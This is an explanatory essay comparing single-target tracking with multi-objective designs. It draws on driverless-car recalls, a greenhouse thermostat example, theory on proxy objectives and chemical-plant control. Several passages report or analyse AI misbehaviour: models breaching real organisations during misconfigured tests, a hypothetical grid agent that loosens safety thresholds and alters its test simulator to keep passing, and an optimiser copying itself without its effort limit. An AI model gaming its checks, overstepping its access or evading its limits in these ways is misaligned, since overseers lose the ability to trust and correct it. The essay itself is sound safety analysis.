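In the Cruise case, obstructed sensors contributed to the wrong conclusion. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a driverless-car error with no reported sensor fault. Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

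Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, such as school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, its software sometimes classified it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the road. The objective was sensible, and moving would have been correct if the bus had been trying to get past. But the software lacked a rule that a car must stay put while the bus's signals are on, regardless of any other assessment.

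The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Combined with the new predictions, a previously harmless rule in another component led the cars to drive past school buses, so a test of the older software would not have found the problem.

Waymo found the cause by analysing how its cars behaved on the road, after they had started passing stopped buses more often. The first known case was on 22 September. In November, Waymo installed a correction so that avoiding obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The incidents led to twelve traffic citations but no collisions. More incidents with school buses followed in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents,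 opened an investigation into them. These later incidents may or may not have the same cause.

A system can also be wrong about whether its situation is real. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. If a model mistakes a live system for part of an exercise, it is making a context error. Carrying on despite knowing that the system is real is a different fault, which better labelling of the test would not fix.

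### Independent sensors

The obvious remedy for a bad sensor is to add more sensors. If the grower buys a second thermometer and the two disagree by two degrees, she knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. With three, the controller can use the middle reading. If the readings are 19.9°C, 20.1°C and 22.0°C, it uses 20.1°C, and the faulty thermometer has almost no influence. Everitt and colleagues' majority vote likewise needs three viewpoints to handle one corrupt source.

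Extra sensors help only if their errors are independent. Three thermometers from one batch may all drift by 0.1°C a week. After 20 weeks they will still agree, and the crop will still be at 18°C. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company Airplanes* describes angle-of-attack vanes on older Boeing models that ice could immobilise, which led to false stall warnings. If ice froze two vanes at the same angle, their readings would agree. Sensors of different kinds, or in different places, are less likely to share a fault. Adding objectives doesn't remove a shared fault if the controller calculates all of them from the same reading.

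Adding sensors does little to fix a context error. The Cruise car's left-hand camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car had the information it needed to stop the manoeuvre, but its software did not use it.

### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares a reading or conclusion with something else that ought to be true. In the greenhouse, the logged temperature can be compared with the heating power. If it is 8°C outside and the house really is at 20°C, the heater should be using its usual power for a 12-degree difference. By week 20 it is using a sixth less, which suggests that the house is either colder than the log shows or losing less heat than before. The grower can find out which with a hand-held thermometer.

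The check works only if the alarm threshold is right. Suppose wind and sun normally change the heating power by up to 10%. An alarm set to ignore changes of that size can't detect a bias smaller than 10% of 12 degrees, or 1.2°C, so the thermometer can drift for 12 weeks before the alarm sounds. A stricter threshold would catch the fault sooner but also produce false alarms, and a grower who gets one every windy week will probably start ignoring them.

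A check of this type eventually stopped the Cruise car. The trapped pedestrian's body impeded the car, so one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software detected the mismatch 5.8 seconds after the impact and brought the car to rest three seconds later. Without the check, the car might have travelled up to 100 feet. But the check was designed to detect a vehicle malfunction, and it took effect only after the car had started dragging her. Checking whether the road was clear before the car moved would have been useful.

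False alarms also cause problems for a taxi. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic in San Francisco may have encouraged designers to make cars clear the road quickly. A car that waits for approval after every bump will sometimes obstruct an ambulance. Koopman still considers a short wait justified after a collision, because the possible situations vary so much.

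Some errors also pass a plausibility check because they are plausible on their own. Side collisions and cars obstructing buses are both ordinary events. The software's conclusions looked wrong only when compared with other facts, such as the pedestrian who had just disappeared or the stop arm that was still out. To catch such errors, someone has to decide in advance which facts the check will compare.

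### Declared operating conditions

Designers can also state the conditions under which a system may act, and require it to stop or hand over to a person when those conditions don't hold. For the greenhouse, the conditions might be that the loading door is shut and that somebody has recently checked the thermometer against a reliable one. The formula for how often to review a set-point can also be used to decide how often to check the thermometer. If each check costs 36 and the bias grows by 0.1°C a week, the best interval is about 17.5 weeks, and the error reaches 1.75°C just before each check.

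Such conditions are most useful when the system can verify them without judging the situation. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports a call for Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. A car can follow that rule with a map and a clock, even if its predictions about buses are wrong. But the rule would not cover school buses that stop outside children's homes, and it would also prevent safe journeys near schools at those times.

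Other conditions depend on the same judgement that may be faulty. A rule against moving when someone may be under the car would not have stopped the Cruise taxi if the same collision software had decided whether the rule applied. Designers can also fail to think of some conditions. If the grower wrote the list before the new glazing went in, it would probably not include a condition about glass.

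A system that recognises a dangerous condition also needs a strict rule for responding to it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane they might not be able to cross, then slow down without stopping.

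## Does pursuing several objectives protect against a wrong one?

Sensor checks and operating conditions can stop a system from acting on a bad reading, but they don't correct a bad objective. A designer who expects the objective to become wrong might give the system several objectives instead of one. The argument for this has three premises. Any single objective may be wrong, as the 20°C target is once the grower changes crops. Several objectives are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. And a system that balances them won't go to extremes for any one of them, which limits the damage from a wrong one.

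The cases so far are enough evidence that any objective may be wrong. Whether pursuing several objectives protects against a wrong one depends on where the objectives come from and how the system combines them.

### Several wants or several guesses

People use "multi-objective" for two designs. In one, the system serves several things people really want. A grower wants warm plants, dry leaves and a low fuel bill, and would still want all three if she knew everything about her crop. In the other, she wants one thing but is unsure how to measure it, so the system hedges between several possible measures. If she learns which measure is right, she should drop the others.

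Like insurance, a hedge accepts a small certain loss to avoid a larger possible one. Under the new glazing, the leaves are 4°C hotter than the air. Suppose the grower knows her crop does best at 20°C but not whether that means air temperature or leaf temperature. The best air temperature is then either 20°C or 16°C. With the same squared loss as before, holding the air at 20°C gives a loss of 0 if air temperature matters and 16 if leaf temperature does. Holding it at 18°C gives a loss of 4 either way. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the hedge cuts the expected loss from 8 to 4 and the worst case from 16 to 4.

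Hedging helps much less if she has good reason to prefer one guess. If she is 90% sure that air temperature matters, holding 20°C has an expected loss of 1.6, while the even compromise at 18°C still has an expected loss of 4. The best setting is 19.6°C, with an expected loss of 1.44. To hedge well, she needs to know how likely each guess is.

### The cost of leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants several things but states only some of them. In the model, the world has L attributes, and the person is better off with more of any of them, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L).

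Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of these four values. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose also that none of the four can fall below zero.

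If the agent optimises all four attributes, it sets each to 5, for a total utility of 20. If it optimises only three, each of those rises to about 5.8, the omitted one falls to zero, and the total is 17.3. With two attributes the total is 14.1, and with one it is 10. In this example, including more attributes in the objective raises total utility, even if some are still missing.

The omitted attributes fall to zero because the agent can always use the resources they take up to raise a listed attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy increases with each listed attribute and the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the agent could still increase the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and raising a listed one.

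That need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually drives utility below any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns or rising costs. (Formally, for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The website doesn't meet the second condition, because with a floor of zero it can't do worse than 10.

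The theorem applies whether the designer leaves out one attribute or nearly all of them, so including many attributes does not by itself make an objective safe. But the theorem describes only the eventual result of optimisation, and an agent may stop well before reaching it.

### An agent that knows when to stop

Suppose the website's agent has only two objectives, revenue and engagement. Both start at 2, while diversity and well-being start at about 6.8. The agent raises revenue and engagement together, taking what it needs equally from diversity and well-being.

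| Each listed attribute | Each omitted attribute | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

The agent raises the total at first, and most of the harm comes at the end. Raising each listed attribute from 7 to 7.07 adds 0.14 to the stated objective but lowers the total by about 1.9. If the designers set a target of 6 for each listed attribute and the agent stops there, the total can still reach 19.5.

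A single objective with a target does even better here. If the agent raises only revenue and stops at 6, up to 19.9 remains attainable, compared with 14.1 if it pursues two objectives without limit. Part of the protection that people attribute to having several objectives therefore comes from putting a limit on each.

A target protects the unlisted attributes only if the agent can reach it. If the target were 8 for each listed attribute, the agent would keep trying, reach only 7.07, and do as much harm as if it had no target. The 19.5 is also an upper limit, because an agent that has stopped doesn't protect diversity or well-being, and something else may still reduce them.

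### Updating the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show what the designers gain by changing the list as they go. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase takes. On the website, the scarcest attribute has the highest sensitivity. At the start, the same resources yield more than three times as much utility through revenue or engagement as through diversity or well-being.

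If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, small changes from the current state that raise the proxy also raise true utility. The designers can let the agent work for a while, look at the result and choose a new list. On the website, they should do this before the listed pair passes 5. The agent must not change the world too much between reviews, and the same limit determines how often the grower should check her dial.

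The guarantee requires an efficient agent, meaning one that lowers an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise a listed one. Without that condition, an agent might wreck diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

Progress can also stall. If three attributes are at 2 and the fourth is at 9.4, the total is 15.4, well short of 20, but the guarantee no longer applies because a two-attribute list has to leave out one of the three scarce attributes. The designers can get past this by listing the scarcest attribute and the most plentiful one while the agent holds the others fixed. Those two then meet at about 6.8, and the total rises to 17.6. Repeating the step leads to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent keep many attributes fixed when nobody has told it about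 them. The designers must also be able to recognise each attribute when it runs short, so a grower who has never heard of root rot would not know to list it.

### Several objectives, one small supply of information

The agent may receive its objective in some form other than a list of attributes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* covers any fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions, including one that combines software tests, human ratings and written principles. The paper asks how much information about people's wants such an objective must contain before a very capable agent can optimise it safely. Its lower bound is

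(1/p) × D(V, q).

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. V is the value below which performance counts as catastrophic. The number q is roughly what the agent would achieve by optimising an objective unrelated to what anyone wants, plus an allowance for luck. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. It is large when q is tiny and V is not.

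If V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or at least four million yes-or-no judgements. The bound applies to the total information, so dividing the same judgements among ten objectives wouldn't help. The bound is very sensitive to its inputs. Four million bits is only half a megabyte, which a large company could collect, but the paper's estimate for an agent that writes software is millions or billions of terabytes, on the assumption that identifying even one acceptable outcome may take terabytes.

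The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People's wants are probably more regular than either version assumes, which would reduce the information needed. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

A hypothetical case in the same paper shows how two objectives can fail together. An agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The tests could have exposed the danger that the outage count didn't reflect, but the agent could influence both measurements.

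The paper does find protection in limiting how hard the agent optimises. It adds a penalty for departing from a harmless default policy, and proves that under mild conditions even a tiny amount of information can make the agent better than the default, if the proxy and the penalty are well chosen. The theorem doesn't provide a way to choose them. Like the target of 6 for the website, the penalty works by restraining the agent, and it would do so even with a single objective.

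### Ways to combine objectives

The damage from a wrong objective also depends on the rule for combining it with the others. Suppose a greenhouse controller has ten units of fuel a night to divide between warming the air and drying it. If the crop needs only one of the two, every unit spent on the other is wasted.

| Rule | Units for drying | Units for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 60% on drying | 10 | 0 |
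| Strict priority, drying first | 10 | 0 |
| Diminishing returns (logarithms), 60% on drying | 6 | 4 |
| Raise whichever score is lower | 5 | 5 |
| Hard constraint of at least 4 for drying, then warmth | 4 | 6 |
| Acceptable ranges starting at 3 for drying and 5 for warmth, then stop | 3 | 5 |

The drying column gives the waste if only warmth matters, and the warmth column gives the waste if only drying matters. The two add up to ten in every row except the last, so those rules can reduce one kind of waste only by increasing the other. With acceptable ranges, the total is eight because the controller leaves two units unused.

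A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Here a unit of drying always adds more to the total than a unit of warmth, so the controller never chooses warmth. Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. If three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), no weights will select (4, 4), because with weights that add up to 1 it scores 4 and one of the extremes scores at least 5. A small change in the weights can then flip the controller from one extreme to the other. Breitfeld and Wettergreen, in *Dynamic Multi-Objective Ergodic Path Planning Using Decomposition Methods*, avoid weighted sums partly for this reason when they plan routes for exploring robots.

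A hard constraint is a condition that the system must meet even when breaking it would serve the other objectives. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes goals that a system must maintain continuously, such as avoiding collisions, from goals that it reaches and then sets aside, such as parking. He argues that a system needs both kinds, because constraints prevent bad outcomes but don't produce progress. A wrong constraint can be harmful because no benefit elsewhere can justify breaking it. If the grower writes 50% humidity when she means 80%, the controller will heat and ventilate all winter to comply.

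Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, is safest when the wrong objective is low on the list, because a lower objective matters only when the ones above it are tied. If the top objective is wrong, the others can't offset it, and if it is measured finely enough, ties almost never happen.

With diminishing returns, each further unit spent on an objective counts for less, so the controller eventually switches to another objective. A rule that always raises the lowest score balances the objectives more strongly. Soft maximin gives the lowest score the most influence but lets the others count a little. These rules stop a wrong objective from using up all the resources once its score is high, but they are vulnerable to a score that never rises. If the humidity sensor sticks at "too damp", a controller that always works on the lowest score spends all ten units on drying. A weighted sum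 that favoured warmth would have ignored the false reading.

### Whether one number is enough

Some researchers doubt that a system needs separate objectives. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They point out that a scalar reward, a single number at each moment, can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as different attitudes to risk and delay.

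In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for a vector reward, with one number for each objective, instead of a scalar. They say that a linear weighting can't reach some compromises and that no scalar can represent some preferences, including strict priority of one objective over another. They also regard scalar rewards as too dangerous for building general AI. They consider vectors more general because a scalar is a vector with one entry.

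Part of this disagreement is about weighted sums rather than single-number scores in general. Scoring each plan by the lower of its two scores also produces a single number, and it selects the (4, 4) plan. A single number can also express strict priority if the scores come in steps. For example, if safety is a whole number and the fuel score is always between 0 and 999, then 1,000 times safety plus fuel gives safety absolute priority. No single number can express strict priority when the higher-ranking score can vary continuously.

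A reward that is earned at each step and added up still cannot capture every task. Suppose the grower wants the house aired exactly once a day, in the morning or the evening, and the reward depends only on the time and the action. If each good plan earns 10, the two bad plans, airing twice and not airing at all, earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns at least as much as a good plan. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of this kind, and gives efficient methods for checking whether a given task is one of them. The problem disappears if the controller records whether it has already aired the house that day and the reward can depend on that record.

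These results concern what a reward can express, as does the older reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors. The hypothesis holds that goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a cumulative scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) distinguishes it from the claim that maximising reward can account for intelligence, so a counterexample to one doesn't automatically refute the other.

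Vamplew and colleagues' best argument for giving a system separate scores, when its objective may go out of date, is that it can adapt faster. The system can learn how to raise each score, including those that currently count for little. If the grower then decides that fuel matters more than growth, the controller can change its behaviour almost immediately. A controller that has only seen one combined score lacks that knowledge. The advantage covers only the objectives that somebody thought to score, so if the grower began to care about the tomatoes' flavour, the controller would still have to learn how to improve it.

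Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have many drives and no single primary objective. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Those are separate drives, but some of the animal evidence looks more like hedging, because it involves several indicators of a single need. The body, for example, regulates salt using taste receptors, signals from ingestion and detectors in the blood.

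### Keeping several quantities in bounds

The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas builds on the same comparison with living things. Organisms practise homeostasis, keeping quantities such as temperature and hydration within a healthy zone, where too much is as harmful as too little. He proposes giving AI systems several objectives of this kind, each with its own target, and penalising deviations in both directions. A simple version minimises the sum of the squared deviations,

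Σ(xᵢ − targetᵢ)².

If errors are squared and added, being 3 units off on each of two objectives gives a penalty of 18, while being 6 off on one and exact on the other gives 36. The system therefore prefers moderate results on all objectives to an extreme result on one. For things like money, where more is nearly always useful, Pihlakas suggests diminishing returns instead of a target. He expects a system with targets to stop once every quantity is close enough to its target, and to accept new targets more easily because less depends on each one.

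His proposal thus combines multiple objectives with boundedness, but he acknowledges that if one target is wrong and out of reach, the system may harm the correct objectives while pursuing it. Squaring the deviations from the targets makes this worse. Suppose four objectives each specify an air temperature, three of them 20°C and the fourth, through a typing error, 40°C. Minimising the sum of squared deviations gives 25°C, and if the error were 60°C it would give 30°C. Minimising the sum of plain distances gives 20°C however large the error is, because each degree moved towards the wrong target adds three degrees of distance from the correct ones and removes only one.

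Systems may also fail to follow correctly stated, bounded objectives. In 2025, Pihlakas and Kuriakose put language models in simple simulations that ran for many steps. The models had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, hold one or more quantities at their targets, or balance objectives with diminishing returns. They understood the objectives and often behaved well for a long time, but then some began to maximise a quantity they were supposed to hold at a target, or pursued one objective and neglected the rest. Some runs succeeded to the end, but a model that had gone wrong usually didn't recover.

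Those failures came after periods of success, so a short test could have missed them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose see signs of an underlying bias towards maximising one objective. The models may instead have been copying their own recent actions, which Arike and colleagues also suspected in their trading simulation. Either way, writing several bounded objectives into the instructions didn't reliably produce bounded behaviour. The experiments didn't include the leading models of 2026.

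A critic of the proposal raises a different problem, which is that a mild optimiser could create a strong one with almost no effort. Suppose a system's objective is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, with a small penalty for effort. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because the extra certainty isn't worth the work. But it might copy its own program, remove the effort penalty from the copy and let the copy build the fortress.

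Pihlakas agrees that this could happen and says that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for safety. But he argues that the original system remains accountable for what the copy does, and that a fortress that damages the original's other objectives counts against it. A properly built copy would also have several objectives of its own, and would stop adding to the walls once another objective needed more attention.

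His reply works if the damage falls on an objective that the system has. If the copy used up something that nobody had listed, the original would not count that as a loss, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems would apply to the copy. The critic's example also depends on a system that has a bounded target but always seeks more certainty of having met it, since a 99.99% chance of having 100 paperclips can always be raised to 99.9999%. A designer could specify that 99% is enough. The system would then have no reason to build the fortress, but it would also have no reason to avoid building it unless another objective supplied one.

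### Objectives that share an error

The second premise, that several objectives are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, requires their errors to be independent, just as adding sensors does. Suppose each of three objectives is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least two are wrong together 2.8% of the time. If half of each objective's errors come from a fault that affects all three, this rises to about 5.8%. Adding more objectives with the same weakness can't bring it below 5%.

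Reward-model ensembles face this problem. A reward model is a program that learns from people's judgements to predict how they would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train language models. An ensemble contains several reward models, perhaps with different random starting values, and uses their average or lowest score. If each model's errors have variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation r, the average of n models has an error variance of

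σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

With r = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half.

Different starting values help with errors that come from chance in training, but not with errors in the ratings themselves. If the raters were too easily impressed by confident answers, every model will have learned the same preference. Even the lowest of five scores is then too high, and training moves the language model towards the answers that the whole ensemble overrates. An ensemble whose members learned from different raters, or from checks on whether the answers were true, would be a better hedge.

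The weekly weight of a few plants would be a better second objective for the grower than another based on the thermometer, because neither an ageing thermometer nor a new kind of glass affects the scales.

### Weights that go out of date

A system with several objectives has more settings to maintain. With three objectives, the grower must keep three targets and two relative weights up to date. If each setting has a 5% chance of becoming outdated in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, although each setting may matter less than a single set-point would.

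The right weights for the objectives can change even when people's priorities don't. Breitfeld and Wettergreen's simulated robots planned routes over terrain where the value of visiting each place kept changing. Each time it plans, their method finds the best available result for each objective separately, then aims for a route about midway between the best and worst results on all of them. They compared it with a planner that always weighted the objectives equally, using 50 random pairs of start and finish points.

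| Objectives | Closeness to the ideal, equal weights | Closeness to the ideal, recalculated balance |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing uncertainty, visiting a region of interest | 0.420 | 0.662 |
| Reducing uncertainty, avoiding risky ground | 0.536 | 0.982 |
| Reducing uncertainty, avoiding risky ground, staying in the sun | 0.530 | 0.793 |

Closeness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the best available result on every objective at once. In the first experiment, equal weights did slightly better at reducing uncertainty but much worse at covering the region of interest. Equal weights don't give objectives equal influence if one has a wider range or is easier to improve.

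The measure favours the new method somewhat, because the measure and the method refer to the same best and worst points. With three objectives, equal weights did slightly better than the new method on sunlight and risk. Planning with the new method also took longer in that experiment, at 16.5 seconds per route instead of 3.3. All the objectives in these experiments were correct, so the results show how to keep the balance between objectives up to date, but not how to handle a wrong objective.

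### When the compromise is the worst option

A compromise between two objectives is useful only if the options in between are tolerable. If a crop needs either 16°C or 20°C and it is unclear which, 18°C is slightly off but tolerable in both cases. But if one planner steers a robot two metres to the left of a rock and another steers it two metres to the right, averaging their instructions steers it into the rock.

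In that case, the mistake is averaging actions. If both planners scored every route and the robot added up the scores, it would not choose the middle route, because each planner would rate that route as a collision. Combining scores is therefore safer than combining actions, provided that the scores reflect what is wrong with the middle route.

Adding the scores from several objectives doesn't help when no compromise between them would work. Suppose the grower finds insects on her plants and can't tell which of two species they are. Predatory mites would control one, and a spray would control the other. The spray also kills the mites, and half a dose is too weak to control the pest. Combining the mites with half a dose of spray would fail against either species, so she should treat fully for the more likely one.

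## When is tracking a single target the better choice?

The grower had to commit to one treatment for her insects because every compromise would have failed. Tracking one temperature can be the better choice even when a compromise is tolerable, because a single target makes a controller simpler to run and easier to check.

If the greenhouse controller removes a quarter of the remaining error every minute, an error of 4°C falls below 0.1°C in 13 minutes. The controller needs only a temperature reading and a set-point, so it can respond to an open door at once without calculating what the warmth is worth.

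The same arithmetic shows that the loop is stable. Each correction removes a fraction k of the error and leaves (1 − k) times as much, so the error shrinks towards zero for any k between 0 and 2. If the heater is twice as strong as the designer assumed, k rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the greenhouse settles faster. The heater would have to be eight times as strong as assumed before the error stopped shrinking. In a real greenhouse, the delay between heating and reading the temperature reduces that margin, but an engineer can calculate by how much.

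A single target also makes errors easy to audit. If the set-point is 20°C and a reliable hand-held thermometer shows a steady 17°C, something is wrong. If the controller instead minimises (T − 20)² + fT, where T is the air temperature and f reflects the price of fuel, its best temperature is 20 − f/2. That is 19°C when f = 2 and 17°C when f = 6, so an inspector who reads 17°C would need that day's fuel price to know whether there is a fault.

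People using a set-point don't have to agree on how much fuel a degree of warmth is worth, although whoever chose 20°C may have made that judgement without writing it down. The audit also covers only the stated objective, so an outdated set-point will pass it.

### 20°C or 26°C?

This example uses invented numbers to show how likely such a change must be before a compromise is worthwhile. With probability p, the grower has changed crops without updating the controller, and the right temperature is now 26°C. Otherwise, it is still 20°C. The loss is again the square of the error.

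A controller that stays at 20°C loses nothing if the crop is the same and 6² = 36 if it has changed, so its average loss is 36p, where p is the probability that the crop has changed. A compromise at 23°C is three degrees off in either case and always loses 3² = 9. Staying at 20°C is therefore better when p is below 1/4.

The grower could also choose a compromise that reflects the odds. The best one is 20 + 6p, with an expected loss of 36p(1 − p).

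| Probability of a change | Loss at 20°C | Loss at 23°C | Best compromise | Loss at best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 9 | 20.3°C | 1.71 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 9 | 20.6°C | 3.24 |
| 25% | 9 | 9 | 21.5°C | 6.75 |
| 50% | 18 | 9 | 23°C | 9 |

The best compromise always has a lower average loss than 20°C, but only by 36p², which is 0.36 when p is 10%. To get that gain, she has to estimate p well. If she acts on an estimate q, she adds 36(q − p)² to the smallest possible loss. With a true probability of 10% and an estimate of 40%, she would set the dial to 22.4°C and lose 6.48 on average, compared with 3.6 at 20°C. Whenever her estimate is more than twice the true probability, she would do better to leave the dial at 20°C.

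The probability p also grows with the time since her last review. If there is a 2% chance each week that the crop changes to one that needs 26°C, p passes 1/4 in the fifteenth week.

Now suppose the thermometer is wrong by 2°C and is equally likely to read high or low. If a controller would otherwise be d degrees from the ideal, its expected loss becomes the average of (d + 2)² and (d − 2)², which is d² + 4. The loss rises to 36p + 4 at 20°C and to 13 at 23°C. Because the error adds 4 to both, hedging between targets does not protect against it, and the threshold is still 1/4.

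The result depends on the squared loss, which rises steeply as errors grow and so favours compromise. If an error of 3°C already ruins the crop and the crop is worth 9, the loss can't exceed 9. Staying at 20°C then gives an average loss of 9p, while 23°C still always gives a loss of 9, so the tracker is never worse. With this cap, the best setting is always the more likely of the two candidates.

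### Choosing what to hold

Both options in that comparison control air temperature, which may be the wrong quantity to control. In *Plantwide control*, Skogestad (2000) treats the choice of what to control as a design problem for chemical plants. He calls control self-optimising when constant set-points give an acceptable loss without being recalculated after each disturbance. A cook does something similar by keeping the oven temperature and baking time at the recipe's values, which usually produces a well-baked cake.

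His criterion is the loss

L = J − J_opt(d),

where J is the actual cost of running the plant and J_opt(d) is the lowest possible cost under disturbance d. Suppose a controller tries to hold a quantity c at the set-point c_s, and the best value under the disturbance is c_opt(d). The total error is then

c − c_opt(d) = (c_s − c_opt(d)) + (c − c_s).

The term in the first brackets is the set-point error, which grows when a disturbance, such as new glazing in the greenhouse, changes the best value. The rest is the implementation error, which comes from poor control or inaccurate measurement, for example by an ageing thermometer.

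A good quantity to hold therefore has a best value that hardly changes and is easy to measure. It must also respond strongly to the controls, as a small example in the same paper shows. The objective is to minimize (u − d)², where u is the control setting and d is a disturbance of at most 1. The engineer can hold one of three quantities, each with a measurement error of up to 1.

| Quantity held at zero | Worst-case loss |
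|---|---|
| 0.1(u − d) | 100 |
| 20u | 1.10 |
| 10u − 5d | 0.36 |

The optimal value of 0.1(u − d) is zero whatever the disturbance d. But this quantity changes by only 0.1 for each unit of the control setting u, so a measurement error of 1 moves u by 10. The quantity 10u − 5d performs best overall, even though its optimal value changes with d.

Skogestad also gives the example of a chemical reactor in which substance A turns into B, the desired product, and B then turns into C. The operator can adjust the holdup, the amount of material in the reactor. If the holdup is too low, little B forms, and if it is too high, most of the B turns into C. Under normal conditions, the reactor can produce at most 20% B.

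He calculated the loss, in percentage points of B, from five changes in the feed and reaction rates and from one implementation error. He wanted an average loss below 0.5. He then repeated the calculation for a feed that contained B instead of C.

| Quantity held constant | Average loss, feed of A and C | Average loss, feed of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Holdup divided by feed rate | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Holdup | 0.18 | 0.89 |
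| Share of A in the reactor | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Ratio of B to A | 0.74 | Infeasible |
| Share of C | 2.80 | 0.32 |
| Share of B | Infeasible | Infeasible |

Holding the share of B, which is what the operator wants, is the worst choice. When the share of A in the feed falls from 80% to 60%, the reactor can produce at most 15% B, so no setting reaches the 20% set-point. When the feed is pure A, the reactor could produce 25% B, so holding 20% gives up five percentage points. The ranking almost reverses with the other feed, and Skogestad finds it hard to explain physically why. He recommends calculating the loss instead of trusting engineering intuition, but warns that the loss does not show when a set-point is becoming impossible to reach.

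In the greenhouse, leaf temperature is a good candidate for a single target because its best value is 20°C under either kind of glass. Suppose a leaf sensor has a typical error of 1°C while the air thermometer is perfect. Holding the leaves at 20°C then gives a weekly penalty of 1 under both kinds of glass, while holding the air at 20°C gives a penalty of 0 under the old glass and 16 under the new. Tracking leaf temperature is the better choice if the chance of new glazing is more than 1 in 16.

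Holding a well-chosen quantity constant works much better when the environment changes than when what people want changes. In another of Skogestad's cases, a column separates propylene from propane. The best share of propylene to leave in the lower product stays between 3.2% and 5.0% when the feed changes, but rises to 13.8% when energy costs five times as much. A change in prices therefore requires new set-points.

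*Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a controller can match the result of continual recalculation by holding a particular quantity at a constant set-point. That quantity must stay optimal under every disturbance, and a feedback controller must be able to hold it.

Skogestad's method also calls for holding one quantity at a set-point for each control that affects the objective, unless a limit already fixes that control. The greenhouse has a heater and vents but only one set-point, so the vents can stay shut while mould spreads. With a humidity set-point, the controller would have to use the vents too. As long as it can meet both set-points, nobody needs to weigh warmth against dryness. Weights become necessary when there are more targets than controls, or when the heater is too weak to keep the greenhouse warm with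 the vents open.

In *Work on self-optimizing control*, Skogestad advises controlling a limit first when running the plant exactly at that limit is cheapest. In one example, propylene must be at least 99.5% pure, and making it any purer reduces profit. Aiming for 99.6% as a safety margin costs about $0.09 a minute, more than twice the loss he considers acceptable.

### Updating set-points or optimising the cost

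Most plants combine a tracker with a slower system that updates its set-points. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in continuous industrial processes, in which an upper layer calculates the most economical operating point and a lower layer tracks it, often with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. A PID controller responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

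The layers work at different speeds. In Skogestad's description, basic control acts within seconds, while the optimiser, who may be an engineer, recalculates perhaps once an hour or once a day, after the plant has settled. Set-points can become outdated between calculations. If a greenhouse optimiser runs every midnight and the fuel price jumps at noon, the controller holds the wrong temperature for twelve hours.

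Model predictive control (MPC) can be used in either design. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the results of possible plans, picks the best plan, carries out its first action and then plans again. When MPC tracks a set-point, it minimises a sum of squared distances. Leaving out a term for the end of the plan, *A comparative study of model approximation methods applied to economic MPC* (2021) gives this as

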